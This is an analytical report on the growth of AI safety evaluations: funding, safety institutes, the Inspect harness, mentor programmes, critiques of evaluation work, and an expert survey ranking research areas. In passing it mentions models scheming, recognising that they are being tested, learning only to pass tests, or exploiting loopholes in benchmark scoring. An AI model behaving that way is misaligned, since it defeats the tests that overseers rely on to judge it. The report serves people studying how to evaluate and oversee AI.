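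The spread of safety institutes began with the UK and the US in 2023 and has reached 11 jurisdictions, according to the OECD article *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The article also describes the US executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary framework for the government to test the most advanced models. The European Commission planned a €10 million tender for evaluation work, according to PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance*.

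AI companies created demand for evaluations through their own safety policies. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie decisions about safeguards and releases to evaluation results. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to release a model only if the risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI rated its o1-preview model as medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it could release the model. A higher rating could have delayed the release by months.

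A company in that position needs the test whatever the software costs. If the result determines whether a product worth billions of dollars can go on sale, the test is worth running at $40,200 as well as at $28,900. A harness might let the company run more tests or get results sooner, but would rarely determine whether it tests at all.

Legal demand was weaker at first, because the rules did not specify which tests to run. *AI Safety Evaluations*, a review written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, found that the main regulations mentioned risk assessments but were vague about methods. Under the final Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools, including benchmarks. Apollo noted in November 2024 that the EU had not yet specified those capabilities, so evaluators had to guess which tests they would need. PauseAI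 reports that a voluntary EU code of practice later called for "state-of-the-art model evaluations".

Company policies had similar gaps. In October 2024, Anthropic was still defining the abilities that would trigger its level-four safeguards, two levels above those its Claude 3 models needed, and Apollo inferred that a full set of tests for that level did not yet exist. Apollo urged governments and other funders to pay for building evaluations as well as running them, since running them is often only about a tenth of the effort. It also expected the shortage of evaluations to grow, because more capable models can do more things that need testing, and agent tasks take longer to build than lists of questions. Apollo builds evaluations for a living, so it stood to gain from this advice, but anyone could check its claims about gaps in the published policies.

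### Hobbhahn's plan for a bigger field

Some of the growth came from deliberate recruitment. Before March 2024, METR used its *Bounty* to ask the public for ideas, specifications and working code for agent tasks that would take a professional more than two hours. In January 2024, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research published a starter guide to evaluations.

The most explicit plan to grow the field was published on November 16, 2024, five days after *The Evals Gap* and three days after Apollo announced its move to Inspect. In *Which evals resources would be good*, Hobbhahn (2024) wanted to make "a serious effort to create a bigger evals field". The plan was largely to "copy-paste" what Neel Nanda had done for interpretability, where tutorials, problem lists and recordings of research in progress had helped newcomers get started.

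Hobbhahn wanted getting started in evaluations to be as simple as logging into Netflix, with material at the right level for each person. Hobbhahn also wanted curiosity to draw people in. One of Nanda's results had once intrigued Hobbhahn enough to spend days replicating it, and Hobbhahn thought that an agent solving a hard test in an unexpected way could have the same effect on others.

In the post, Hobbhahn asked for eight kinds of resource. The main ones were a long list of open problems, more tutorials for Inspect and a detailed guide to building evaluations. He also wanted demonstrations to show people outside the field what agents could do, videos of professionals at work, discussions of important papers, a Slack workspace for the field, and workshops at large conferences. The videos mattered because much of the skill was not written down. A finished paper might not explain which transcripts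 the researchers had chosen to read, or why.

Inspect already had a repository of examples, but Hobbhahn wanted ones that explained the evaluator's reasoning, included complicated agents and showed how to test each component. AISI had recently opened a Slack workspace for Inspect, and Hobbhahn planned to watch it to see whether there was demand for a general one. The planned tutorials could teach Inspect as a common tool, which would not have been possible if every group still used its own software.

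Hobbhahn thought $50,000 to $100,000 would be enough for the first year. Most grants would be between $5,000 and $15,000, to let somebody work on these resources full time for a few months, so the budget would pay for between three and 20 grants. Even $100,000 is only 0.4% of what Open Philanthropy spent on its first benchmark call.

One person who replied ran a start-up that designed safety evaluations. They preferred Inspect to METR's Vivaria, but thought METR's agent was better than Inspect's basic one and that their own weak agent was making them miss useful results. They had no time to improve it, so they wanted somebody to release a better one for free. They also suspected that TransformerLens and its tutorials had done a lot to popularize interpretability.

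The plan led to *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, a shared document to which several researchers and AISI contributed. It estimates the difficulty and duration of many of its projects. Improving an existing benchmark would take between two days and a month. Replicating one of Apollo's results on scheming is rated easy and would take up to four weeks. Another section is a request for people to convert benchmarks to Inspect, with six candidates listed. According to that section, it is probably fine to have several good versions of the same benchmark.

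A harder project was to pick an ability mentioned in a company's safety policy and build the missing test for it. Hobbhahn thought this might be the fastest way to show enough skill to get hired. In early 2025, *Evals projects I'd like to see* encouraged readers to apply for Open Philanthropy's new grants and referred them to Hobbhahn's list for more ideas. A newcomer could find a gap in a company's policy, a description of a project to fill it, a free harness to build it on and possible funding, all within a few months. Nobody seems to have counted how many people did so.

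### How MATS chose its mentors

MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has published unusually detailed figures on how it chooses between research areas. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 trainees ("scholars"). MATS had room for about 80 scholars. It grouped the mentor applicants, the accepted mentors and the scholars by the mentor's main area of work.

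| Area | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Scholars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| Agency (theory of agents and cooperation) | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |

MATS accepted 57% of the people who applied to be mentors in evaluations and 29% of those who applied in interpretability. If it had accepted the same proportion in every area, it would have had about six evaluation mentors instead of eight, and about 11 interpretability mentors instead of seven. Interpretability still had one more scholar than evaluations, because its mentors took more scholars each.

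Twelve outside advisers, including Hobbhahn and Nanda, rated the applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own areas. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged at least 7, and some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep its research varied. Six of the advisers worked on interpretability and five on alignment evaluations or demonstrations, so evaluators did not dominate the panel. MATS had also decided after its previous winter programme to make interpretability less dominant.

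Evaluation competed directly with other safety research for places in the MATS programme, but oversight and control, which covers methods for supervising AI and limiting the harm it can do, gained even more than evaluation did. Advisers' opinions of the research decided the allocation. Free software could have influenced those opinions by making evaluation projects more practical in a short programme, but MATS does not mention this.

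Later cohorts don't show whether the shift continued. MATS received 115 mentor applications for summer 2025. By summer 2026 it had replaced its tracks with broader ones, and most evaluation work probably belongs to a large "empirical" track. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for the summer 2026 programme, or about one offer for every 18 applicants. Because the number of places limits how many people are trained, a tool that helps more people get ready to apply would do little to increase that number.

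### The order of events

| Date | Funding, demand and recruitment | Harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | | EleutherAI publishes the first numbered version of its harness |
| June 2023 | The UK department has one AI researcher | |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; AISI starts building its evaluation team; Open Philanthropy opens two calls | |
| January 2024 | Hobbhahn publishes a starter guide | |
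| May 2024 | AISI has more than 30 technical researchers; the $2 million companion call closes | AISI releases Inspect |
| July 2024 | The benchmark call closes after $25 million | |
| November 2024 | Apollo publishes *The Evals Gap*; Hobbhahn publishes the plan for a bigger field | AISI launches Inspect Evals; Apollo adopts Inspect |
| Winter 2024–25 | MATS accepts eight evaluation mentors | |
| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy opens its second evaluation call | |
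| October–December 2025 | | Anthropic releases Petri and Bloom |
| June 2026 | US executive order on voluntary testing | AISI releases its Engineering Playbook |

Inspect could not have been the original cause of the funding and the government hiring, because both began before its release. It could still have had a large effect afterwards. From November 2024 on, new money, recruitment efforts and software arrived too close together to separate their effects by dates alone.

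### How demand produced Inspect

AISI paid for the development of Inspect because it needed a tool to test models. The UK government described Inspect as AISI's "homegrown" platform when it released the software. Husain (2025) reports in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* that Allaire developed it during a sabbatical at AISI, which used it for nearly all its automated evaluations.

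The motives went beyond AISI's own needs. Allaire, quoted by UK AISI, wanted to give governments, researchers and companies a common foundation for testing models together. Apollo Research also had the impression that the developers were building for the wider field "in addition to their own use cases". This wish to collaborate was a response to demand, since governments and companies had agreed at Bletchley to cooperate on testing.

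Government demand therefore helped produce both Inspect and many of the evaluations that run on it. The two would have grown together even if Inspect had saved researchers no time. Without Inspect, researchers would also have had alternatives. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2023 call that most tasks in METR's standard format would probably be eligible, so people building agent tests already had a common format before Inspect came out.

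A tool can still increase growth that it did not start. Suppose funders spend $1 million a year on evaluations like the 30-task test, then triple their spending. The table shows how many evaluations they could fund if each cost $40,200 to build from scratch or $28,900 to build on Inspect.

| Annual spending | From scratch | On Inspect |
|---|---:|---:|
| $1 million | 25 | 35 |
| $3 million | 75 | 104 |

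Inspect adds ten evaluations a year without the extra money and 29 with it. The money adds 50 evaluations without Inspect and 69 with it. There is no single correct way to divide the total increase of 79 between them, because 19 of the extra evaluations happen only if both changes do. The example assumes that there are enough people to do the work and that funders spend all the savings on more evaluations. If trained people are scarce, as they seem to be at MATS, both effects would be smaller.

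### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Open Philanthropy's 2023 call funded tests of what agents can do but excluded tests of whether they refuse harmful requests, even though both need much of the same software. Both kinds could use Inspect from May 2024, so comparing their growth could help show how much the funding mattered. It probably mattered a lot if tests of ability grew much faster, but was probably not decisive if the two kinds grew at similar rates. A researcher would have to check for other funders, since AISI and AI companies also had reasons to support tests of refusal.

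The companion call offered funding for studies that gain little from an evaluation harness, such as opinion polls and randomised trials of office workers. If completed projects per dollar rose for agent benchmarks after Inspect's release but stayed the same for these studies, Inspect would be a plausible reason. But $2 million pays for few projects, so one unusually productive group could change the result.

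Comparing safety institutes could show what happens when a tool is available without much funding. Inspect is free to all of them, but their budgets vary widely. If the amount of testing closely follows budgets, as the absence of documented model runs in Kenya and Canada might suggest, free software is not enough to get an institute started. Some institutes may also have chosen to concentrate on other work, so a researcher would need to find out what each one had tried to do.

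Interpretability is of limited use as a comparison because it had both free software and teaching materials, namely Nanda's tutorials and problem lists, which Hobbhahn copied for evaluations. Studying either field on its own would not show how much of the growth came from the software and how much from the teaching.

Rejected grant applications might provide the best evidence of how much funding mattered. Open Philanthropy could check how many applicants who narrowly missed getting money for a benchmark built it anyway. If most did, funding mattered less than one would expect from the sums involved. It could then ask funded and rejected applicants which harness they used and what they would have done without it. Comparing projects planned before May 2024 with similar ones planned a year later would make the answers more informative, though better models and more experienced researchers would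 also have made the later projects easier.

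## Complaints that there is too much evaluation work, and replies

People who say there is too much evaluation work can mean at least four things: that evaluations take too large a share of AI safety effort, that many are redundant or uninformative, that they help companies build stronger models, or that they make dangerous development look acceptable without limiting it. Only the first complaint is a claim of oversupply, because it compares the next evaluation with other safety work. The complaints also call for different remedies. A funder who accepted the first would move money to other research, while a funder worried about uninformative tests might pay for fewer evaluations and spend more on each.

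### Too large a share of safety work

In *PSA*, a short forum post from June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) write that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, which would mean getting AI far more capable than humans to follow human instructions or share human values. They list the Alignment Research Center, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independent researchers. Much of the rest of the safety community does indirect work, such as capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy and control.

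Nguyen and Barnett, neither of whom works on alignment, wrote the post quickly after meeting someone who assumed that a large fraction of the community worked on the problem directly. They did not say that the division of labour was a mistake, and later said they were neutral about whether it was good or bad. They also called their original title unnecessarily provocative.

In the first reply under the post, a commenter estimates that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The commenter counts research on supervising AI, interpretability and behavioural red teaming, expecting many lessons from current models to remain important for stronger ones. If "a few hundred" means 200 to 300, that is between a third and a half of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount. The two sides seem to agree fairly well about what people are doing but disagree about how much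 of it to call alignment.

The commenter also thinks it plausible that better scientific understanding and better measurement tools are "most of the action". This is a good argument for evaluations, since anyone who invents a way to make models more honest needs to test whether it works. But the commenter concedes that machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community underrate foundational work and methods meant for AI of any ability.

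Much of this dispute depends on whether lessons from today's models will apply to superintelligence. Another commenter guesses that the sceptics think easy progress now comes from methods that rely on the model being weak, so people who try to align current systems drift towards methods that will later fail. Evaluations have this problem too, because a stronger model may be better at noticing that it is being tested. Someone else in the discussion defends theory by arguing that nobody can safely experiment on a superintelligence, since building one is the danger. That is a reason to want more theory even if theory will probably fail, but it doesn't make tests of weaker models worthless.

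*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) suggests how a field could end up with the wrong priorities. Wentworth compares most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see, and imagines two newcomers to the field. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between models. He gets some small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether he has made humanity safer.

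The engineer in BlueDot's sprint built a working evaluation on Bob's topic within a week. A harness could well strengthen the selection Wentworth describes by letting people reach a tangible result sooner, but Wentworth does not mention harnesses or evaluations. Wentworth also assumes that most of the field works on easy problems instead of important ones, but grants that the easy problems could be the right ones.

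A large share is an excess only if the next person would do more good elsewhere. Suppose that every doubling of the number of people on a topic adds the same amount of value. One more person then adds an amount proportional to

**w × p / n**

where w is the importance of the topic, p is the newcomer's chance of making progress on it, and n is the number of people already there. Take 100 people working on evaluations and 20 on the theory of aligning superintelligence. If the two topics are equally important and equally hard to contribute to, the next theorist adds five times as much as the next evaluator. But if a newcomer is ten times less likely to make progress on theory, that person adds twice as much by working on evaluations, even though five-sixths of the people are already there. These numbers are invented, and the value of extra people may not fall off in this way.

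Wentworth's own account suggests that p varies enormously between people. Wentworth thinks that the field recruits mostly through university effective altruism clubs, which attract fairly typical science and engineering students, and that progress on the hard problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. If that is true, moving the typical evaluator into theory would achieve little. Wentworth therefore proposes recruiting different people, preferably into a separate community that rewards progress on the hard problems.

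Work that is easy to start may also be useful training. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun wished that the typical safety researcher were more ambitious, and complained that jobs and funding favour less ambitious work. One commenter replied that the typical safety researcher is probably new to the field and perhaps to research, and should not be much more ambitious yet. Another argued that narrow projects are valuable because they give quick feedback, though people in a field that favours them can get a skewed idea of what matters. Braun agreed that new researchers should do narrow work, as long as they know why they are doing it.

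The complaint about funding is plausible. A funder who pays for an evaluation can point to a finished product, whereas theoretical research may produce no result and policy work may not change any policy. Braun adds that ambitious proposals are hard to judge because they often lack short-term milestones. But a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the organisation had granted about $40 million over the past year for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. That was more than it had spent on its two "flagship" calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024, presumably the call for agent benchmarks and its companion, which together came to $27 million. The grantmaker wanted to spend more on ambitious work and did not think the figure settled the argument. Still, a shortage of money seems to be only part of the problem. Another commenter said that only a few dozen people can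 seriously assess an ambitious proposal, and that they often have favourite projects of their own.

Some people want evaluations to make up a larger share of safety work. Dahlgren, in *Should we all be doing evals?* (2026), argues that safety work should centre on them because an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, may already be under way. Expecting danger soon can strengthen the case for evaluations, because theory that takes ten years to mature is less useful if the danger arrives in two, while a test of the newest model is useful immediately, provided somebody acts on the result.

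### Redundant or uninformative tests

Many evaluations may exist because people feel that something must be done, and an evaluation is something. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, raised this as a concern and not as a confident conclusion. Ngo judges an idea for an evaluation by four criteria:

1. Researchers can measure the thing rigorously. A model's effect on the economy fails this test, because it depends heavily on how society uses the model.
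2. The results are informative over a wide range of ability. A pass-or-fail test is useful only when models are close to passing.
3. The test measures something clearly worrying, such as hacking or deception.
4. The results motivate a useful response.

Ngo often sees proposals that fail all four criteria. The 30-task hacking test would do well on rigour and on measuring something worrying. It would need tasks that vary widely in difficulty, a strength of METR's time horizon, to stay informative as models improve. It would fail the last criterion unless somebody had decided how to respond to a high score. Ngo thinks working out that response is often more valuable than building another test, because often nobody else will do it.

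This is mainly advice on choosing evaluations and could apply to a field of any size, but it also bears on how easily people enter the field. Ngo worries that because evaluations are unusually easy to get started with, people overlook how hard it is to make a good one. A commenter called Raemon had thought of evaluations as what people do when they can't make progress on harder problems, and found it interesting that an evaluation could be easy to begin but hard to make useful.

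A harness could widen this gap because it saves a larger share of the work on a pilot than on a finished evaluation. It would therefore probably add more pilots than finished evaluations, and some of those pilots will end up online without human baselines or careful checks.

Even so, a field with many weak evaluations can be worth funding. Ngo expects quality to vary greatly, as it does in most science. If one evaluation in 20 is worth 100 units and each of the others is worth one, the average is about six. A funder who paid three units for each would do well overall, although 19 of the 20 would be worth less than they cost. The complaint is stronger if the extra evaluations are less likely to include an excellent one. That could happen if the best researchers would have built theirs anyway and easy entry mainly attracts people with weaker ideas.

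Solanke (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and concludes that the field suffers from "fragmentation rather than scarcity". Benchmarks often use the same name for different measurements. For instance, "refusal rate" can mean how often a model refuses harmful requests, where a high score is good, or harmless ones, where a high score is bad. Anyone comparing models by headline scores could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The code for 137 of the benchmarks is also stale, so later users may have to repair it.

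Disagreement between benchmarks is a different problem from duplication. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 tests of agents' behaviour, reports that different benchmarks produce contradictory rankings. Dropping one of two tests that disagree might lose information if they measure different things, but it would help if the dropped test is wrong. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five benchmark developers and found a gap between how useful people expect safety benchmarks to be and how useful they are for testing deployed systems. More tests of the same kind would not obviously close that gap.

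Solanke recommends clear definitions of each measurement, long-term upkeep, and audits for duplicated coverage. The best-known benchmarks cluster around familiar risks, while several risks that matter in real deployments are covered by newer or more specialised tests. One risk can therefore have too many tests while another has too few, and a general cut to evaluation funding might remove tests that are still needed.

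### Help for companies that want stronger models

A benchmark shows developers where their models fall short, and a public score gives them a reason to improve. On safety forums, people complain about this mainly with tests of programming and machine learning research. Companies want models to have those abilities, both to sell and to help build the next model. Solanke's catalogue includes PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training, the later stage of making a model, with limited computing power. Safety researchers want to know when AI can do this work because it could speed up AI development dangerously, but a company may want the same test to help it develop that ability sooner.

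Some of these critics blame funders, who get a visible product and can stay on good terms with the companies that use it. The $25 million that Open Philanthropy spent on agent benchmarks is an obvious target, because the funder preferred tasks from real jobs. A company that sells a software engineering agent has good reason to build a test of software engineering. If the company would have built one anyway, a grant for a similar test adds little knowledge, unless the company would have kept its results private.

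Defenders reply that companies already have internal tests, so one more public benchmark will hardly affect their progress, but it lets governments and the public see how capable the models are without relying on what companies choose to tell them. This is a good reply for abilities that companies already measure carefully. A new test of a neglected ability tells the public more but also helps developers more, so the case for publishing it is less clear. The evaluator could publish the scores and keep the tasks private, which would preserve most of the public benefit while making the test harder to train on.

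Defenders also say that the public needs to know how close AI is to doing AI research. Ngo doubts that tests of automated machine learning research persuade many people, because the results worry only those who already think AI could threaten humanity's survival. Daniel Eth disagreed in a comment, arguing that most people who dismiss the danger do so because it sounds like science fiction, and that it will sound less so when AI is automating AI research. The same tests might also help show when AI can take over some safety research, which would be useful for planning even if they persuaded nobody.

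The complaint is weaker for behavioural evaluations. If a company trains its model to do better on a test of honesty, the likely result is a more honest model, although the model may only learn to pass the test. Tests of knowledge about biological weapons have little commercial value. The number of evaluations matters less here than which abilities they measure. A harness might add to the harm by making it easy to rerun a test after every change in training, but frontier companies can easily afford software that does this.

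### Making dangerous development look acceptable

Alfour goes furthest of the critics in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026), and thinks that evaluation projects should get no further investment and should plausibly stop altogether. The essay is about organisations that test companies' models from outside, mainly Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Alfour advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and recommends ControlAI to readers as a better use of their money and time.

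Alfour's argument starts from a document in which Apollo explained how its work was supposed to make AI safer. The document assumed, among other things, that regulations would require independent audits and action after a worrying result. Evaluators can find a danger, but someone else needs the power to act on it. Alfour says that no regulations of this kind exist, and knows of no company that has had to delay or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation.

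Several commenters replied that regulations do exist. One listed the EU's AI Act and laws in New York, California, Texas and South Korea, and said that evaluators had often helped get such rules passed. Another pointed out that the EU's code of practice calls for external evaluations of models with systemic risk. These examples weaken the claim that there is no regulation, but Alfour's point about consequences is harder to answer, because the EU code is voluntary and an audit requirement does not by itself force a company to hold back a dangerous model.

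Other replies argue for developing tests before passing laws, because lawmakers find it difficult to require a test that nobody has built. If evaluation organisations already have working methods, a new law only has to require companies to cooperate. Lawmakers could instead create a powerful agency and let it invent the tests later, but one commenter thought this would take more political will and might produce bureaucracy that achieves little.

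This is a reasonable case for some evaluation work, but it doesn't show how much is enough. The case would be stronger if lawmakers had said they were waiting for better tests. If they have used voluntary testing as a reason to delay legislation, Alfour is closer to the truth. Records of hearings and drafts of bills could help settle this, and would be better evidence than the number of published evaluations.

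Alfour also thinks that evaluators reverse the burden of proof. Because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, Alfour wants companies to prove, before they continue their research, that it will not do so. Outside evaluators accept that development goes ahead unless someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. The UK institute says that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", so passing its tests could not meet Alfour's standard.

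A commenter replied that the burden of proof falls on the public anyway, at least in common-law countries, because companies may do whatever no law forbids. Evaluators did not create that rule, and changing it means convincing legislators. The commenter compared AI with medicines in the United States, where decades of weaker rules came before a 1962 law that made manufacturers prove that their drugs worked. The comparison gives some support to both sides, because the earlier rules made a strict system easier to build but were not enough to make legislators build one, and public anger over a disaster helped bring about the 1962 law.

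An accurate test result can also make people complacent. Another commenter argued that evaluators think of their work as cooperative, because nobody should regret learning a fact. But someone who hears that today's model can't cause a catastrophe may worry about something else instead, and regret it when the next model can. Evaluators could reduce this danger by reporting how fast scores are rising and how soon a model might cross the threshold.

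Alfour's last argument is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. The companies decide whether and when evaluators get access to unreleased models, and under what confidentiality terms. Insiders told Alfour that they could not criticise companies publicly without losing access. In an interview Alfour quotes, METR's chief executive would not describe METR's work so far as "actually providing meaningful oversight", because confidentiality agreements left it without formal authorisation to raise an alarm.

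A commenter who disliked most of the essay still thought this concern about access was a good one, but objected to Alfour's use of former jobs and friendships as evidence, arguing that expertise is scarce and that financial regulators also hire from the firms they oversee. Someone else replied that evaluators from outside the companies' social circle would be very valuable. Getting them would require more evaluation organisations, or at least different ones. A free harness makes it easier for such outsiders to test models that are already on sale, but it can't give them early access.

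Alfour also claims that evaluations draw effort away from campaigning for regulation. This is plausible for philanthropic grants and for people who would be happy in either job. It is much less plausible for the UK institute's £66 million a year, since the government would be very unlikely to give that money to a campaign against superintelligence. Also, many evaluators are engineers and may not be good at persuading politicians.

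### What the critics blame

The critics differ about the cause as much as about the complaint.

| Critic | Date | Main complaint | Cause, according to the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | July 2024 | Many evaluations are uninformative | Pressure to do something; evaluations are easy to start |
| Wentworth | 2024 | Most researchers work on easy problems | Rewards for visible results; company incentives; recruitment |
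| Alfour | Early 2026 | Outside testing helps companies | Dependence on companies; reluctance to campaign openly |
| Solanke | April 2026 | Benchmarks are fragmented and badly maintained | Attention after GPT-4; no shared definitions or norms for upkeep |
| Nguyen and Barnett | June 2026 | Few people work directly on aligning superintelligence | None given |
| Braun | 2025 or later | Research lacks ambition | Jobs and funding |

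None of the complaints includes Inspect or any other harness as a cause, so the idea that free software led to them by producing more evaluation work is an inference.

Wentworth's explanation is company incentives, which have nothing to do with software. In Wentworth's hypothetical, a chief executive wants to win the race to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks that safety is incompatible with racing, while another has a theory that might allow it if read generously. The company adopts the second adviser's theory, and the research that fits it gets jobs and prestige. Alfour's explanation is about the safety community itself. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Alfour complains that policy organisations worry too much about respectability, when most politicians and members of the public have never heard of the danger. Evaluation organisations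 suit people who care about extinction but don't want to say so publicly.

The complaint that comes closest to blaming cheap tools is a comment on the forum LessWrong by Rogers, who thinks that evaluations are over-represented because they are tractable, easy to report on, apparently useful and "low-resource", and don't require a computer science degree. By "low-resource", Rogers means that an evaluator needs neither special hardware nor access to a model's internal workings. Evaluators can do without both because companies sell access to their models over the internet, and this would be true even if evaluators wrote all their own software. A harness may help people without a computer science degree, but Rogers does not say so. The comment mentions the UK institute, so it dates from 2023 at the earliest and could be older than Inspect.

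A harness could still have contributed without the critics noticing, since people who see many new evaluations may not know or care what software they run on. But less than three months after Inspect came out, Ngo was already remarking on how easy evaluations were to start, which is early for Inspect to have been the main reason. Solanke's catalogue also gives little support to the idea that a harness contributed. New benchmarks rose by 307% in 2023 to a peak of 57, which Solanke links to the release of GPT-4, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. The catalogue may well have missed some recent benchmarks, since the number of safety papers kept rising, but the surge it records came before Inspect.

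At least one of the complaints is also older than Inspect. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) warned that far fewer people worked on alignment than outsiders thought, and Nguyen and Barnett gave a similar warning three years later. The growth of evaluation work after May 2024 therefore cannot have started this complaint, though it may have made it more common.

People make similar complaints about interpretability, and perhaps any subject that grows large enough attracts them. *A rocket interpretability analogy* (2024) complains that interpretability increasingly dominates alignment research, and suggests the reason is that it helps companies get more out of their models, much as the technology for landing on the moon also helped with missiles. A commenter on Braun's post says interpretability was probably bad for AI safety overall because of what its researchers could have done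 instead.

Research mentors, funders and hiring managers are especially well placed to judge whether the field has too many people, because they see both the applicants and the alternatives. Few seem to have said publicly that evaluations are overcrowded. A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a post about hiring, says that work within current approaches is better funded and more populated than theory, and calls it "inevitably streetlighting", but does not single out evaluations. Hobbhahn, who hires evaluators and so has an obvious interest in the answer, wanted a bigger field. A mentor who thinks the field is crowded can turn down the next evaluation project without publishing anything.

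## Expert surveys and quality audits: whether more evaluations are needed

The complaint that there are too many evaluations is about the value of adding another. Two ways to check it are to ask researchers which work deserves more money and to examine whether companies and governments can get the answers they need from existing evaluations.

### What 53 experts favoured in early 2025

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, most of whom had published papers in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

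Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, measuring importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, measuring tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings, which left 76.

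| Rank | Area | Promise | Raters |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Detecting unmeasured or hidden abilities | 18.59 | 16 |
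| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 17.40 | 14–15 |
| 32 | Debate | 14.35 | 10 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 13.81 | 8 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 10.96 | 11 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis (interpretability) | 10.86 | 6–7 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 4.67 | 3 |

O'Brien and colleagues counted six of the top ten areas as work on better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They concluded that this work was underfunded relative to its importance.

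The ranking depends heavily on the tractability question. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem on which Alice made no progress in Wentworth's story, means getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Experts rated it slightly more important than evaluation methodology (4.25 against 4.14), but it ranked 25 places lower because they doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much (3.25 against 4.20). Someone who thinks the field should make longer bets could accept both ratings and still reject the ranking. Embedded agency, part of the theory of ideal agents, scored lower on both questions, with 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. The lowest-ranked areas are mostly theories of why deep learning works, which few critics of evaluation are asking for.

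Many of the scores come from three or four people each. If a fourth person had rated the evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and answered "neutral" to both questions, the area would have fallen from second to joint 14th. The results for hidden abilities and evaluation methodology are more reliable, because about 15 people rated each and they mostly agreed.

O'Brien and colleagues also encouraged people to rate only the areas they knew, so many of the people who rated evaluations probably build them. Nobody compared all 105 areas. But specialists did not always favour their own subject: feature and circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability, averaged only 3.43 for importance, and its raters disagreed widely.

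The tractability question comes closest to testing for oversupply, because it asks about additional money. Respondents mostly agreed that more money for cyber evaluations would bring progress, which suggests the field did not already have all it could use. The money might still have done more good elsewhere. The survey also closed in March 2025, before most of that year's growth in safety papers.

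Some respondents wanted better automation and tools for rigorous evaluation. Inspect had been freely available for more than seven months when the survey opened, so either it did not meet their needs or they had not used it. Of the 31 respondents who favoured the top-ranked approaches, five said the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for talented people.

### Neglected work, and a poll on benchmarks

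In a 2025 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens looked more broadly at what is neglected and concluded, after three months of work, that advocacy gets too little money compared with research. The executive summary includes a quick estimate that work on putting safety ideas into practice receives less than a tenth as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate.

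These figures give some support to Alfour's view that more people should campaign for regulation. Dickens did not compare different kinds of technical research, so the figures are not specific to evaluations. Two of the projects suggested in the summary would even increase the demand for evaluations: drafting laws that require dangerous-capability evaluations before a model's release, and using evaluation results in demonstrations for policymakers.

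In 2026, CaML, the group behind the MORU Bench, polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 statements about alignment. One was that benchmarks will become useless because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. "Useless" meant that people should no longer treat the results as evidence of how models behave outside tests. Respondents' comments were mixed. One expected some benchmarks to fail and others to survive, and worried more about models exploiting loopholes in the scoring. Another could have answered anywhere from strong agreement to strong disagreement, depending on how many benchmarks had to become useless, and to what degree.

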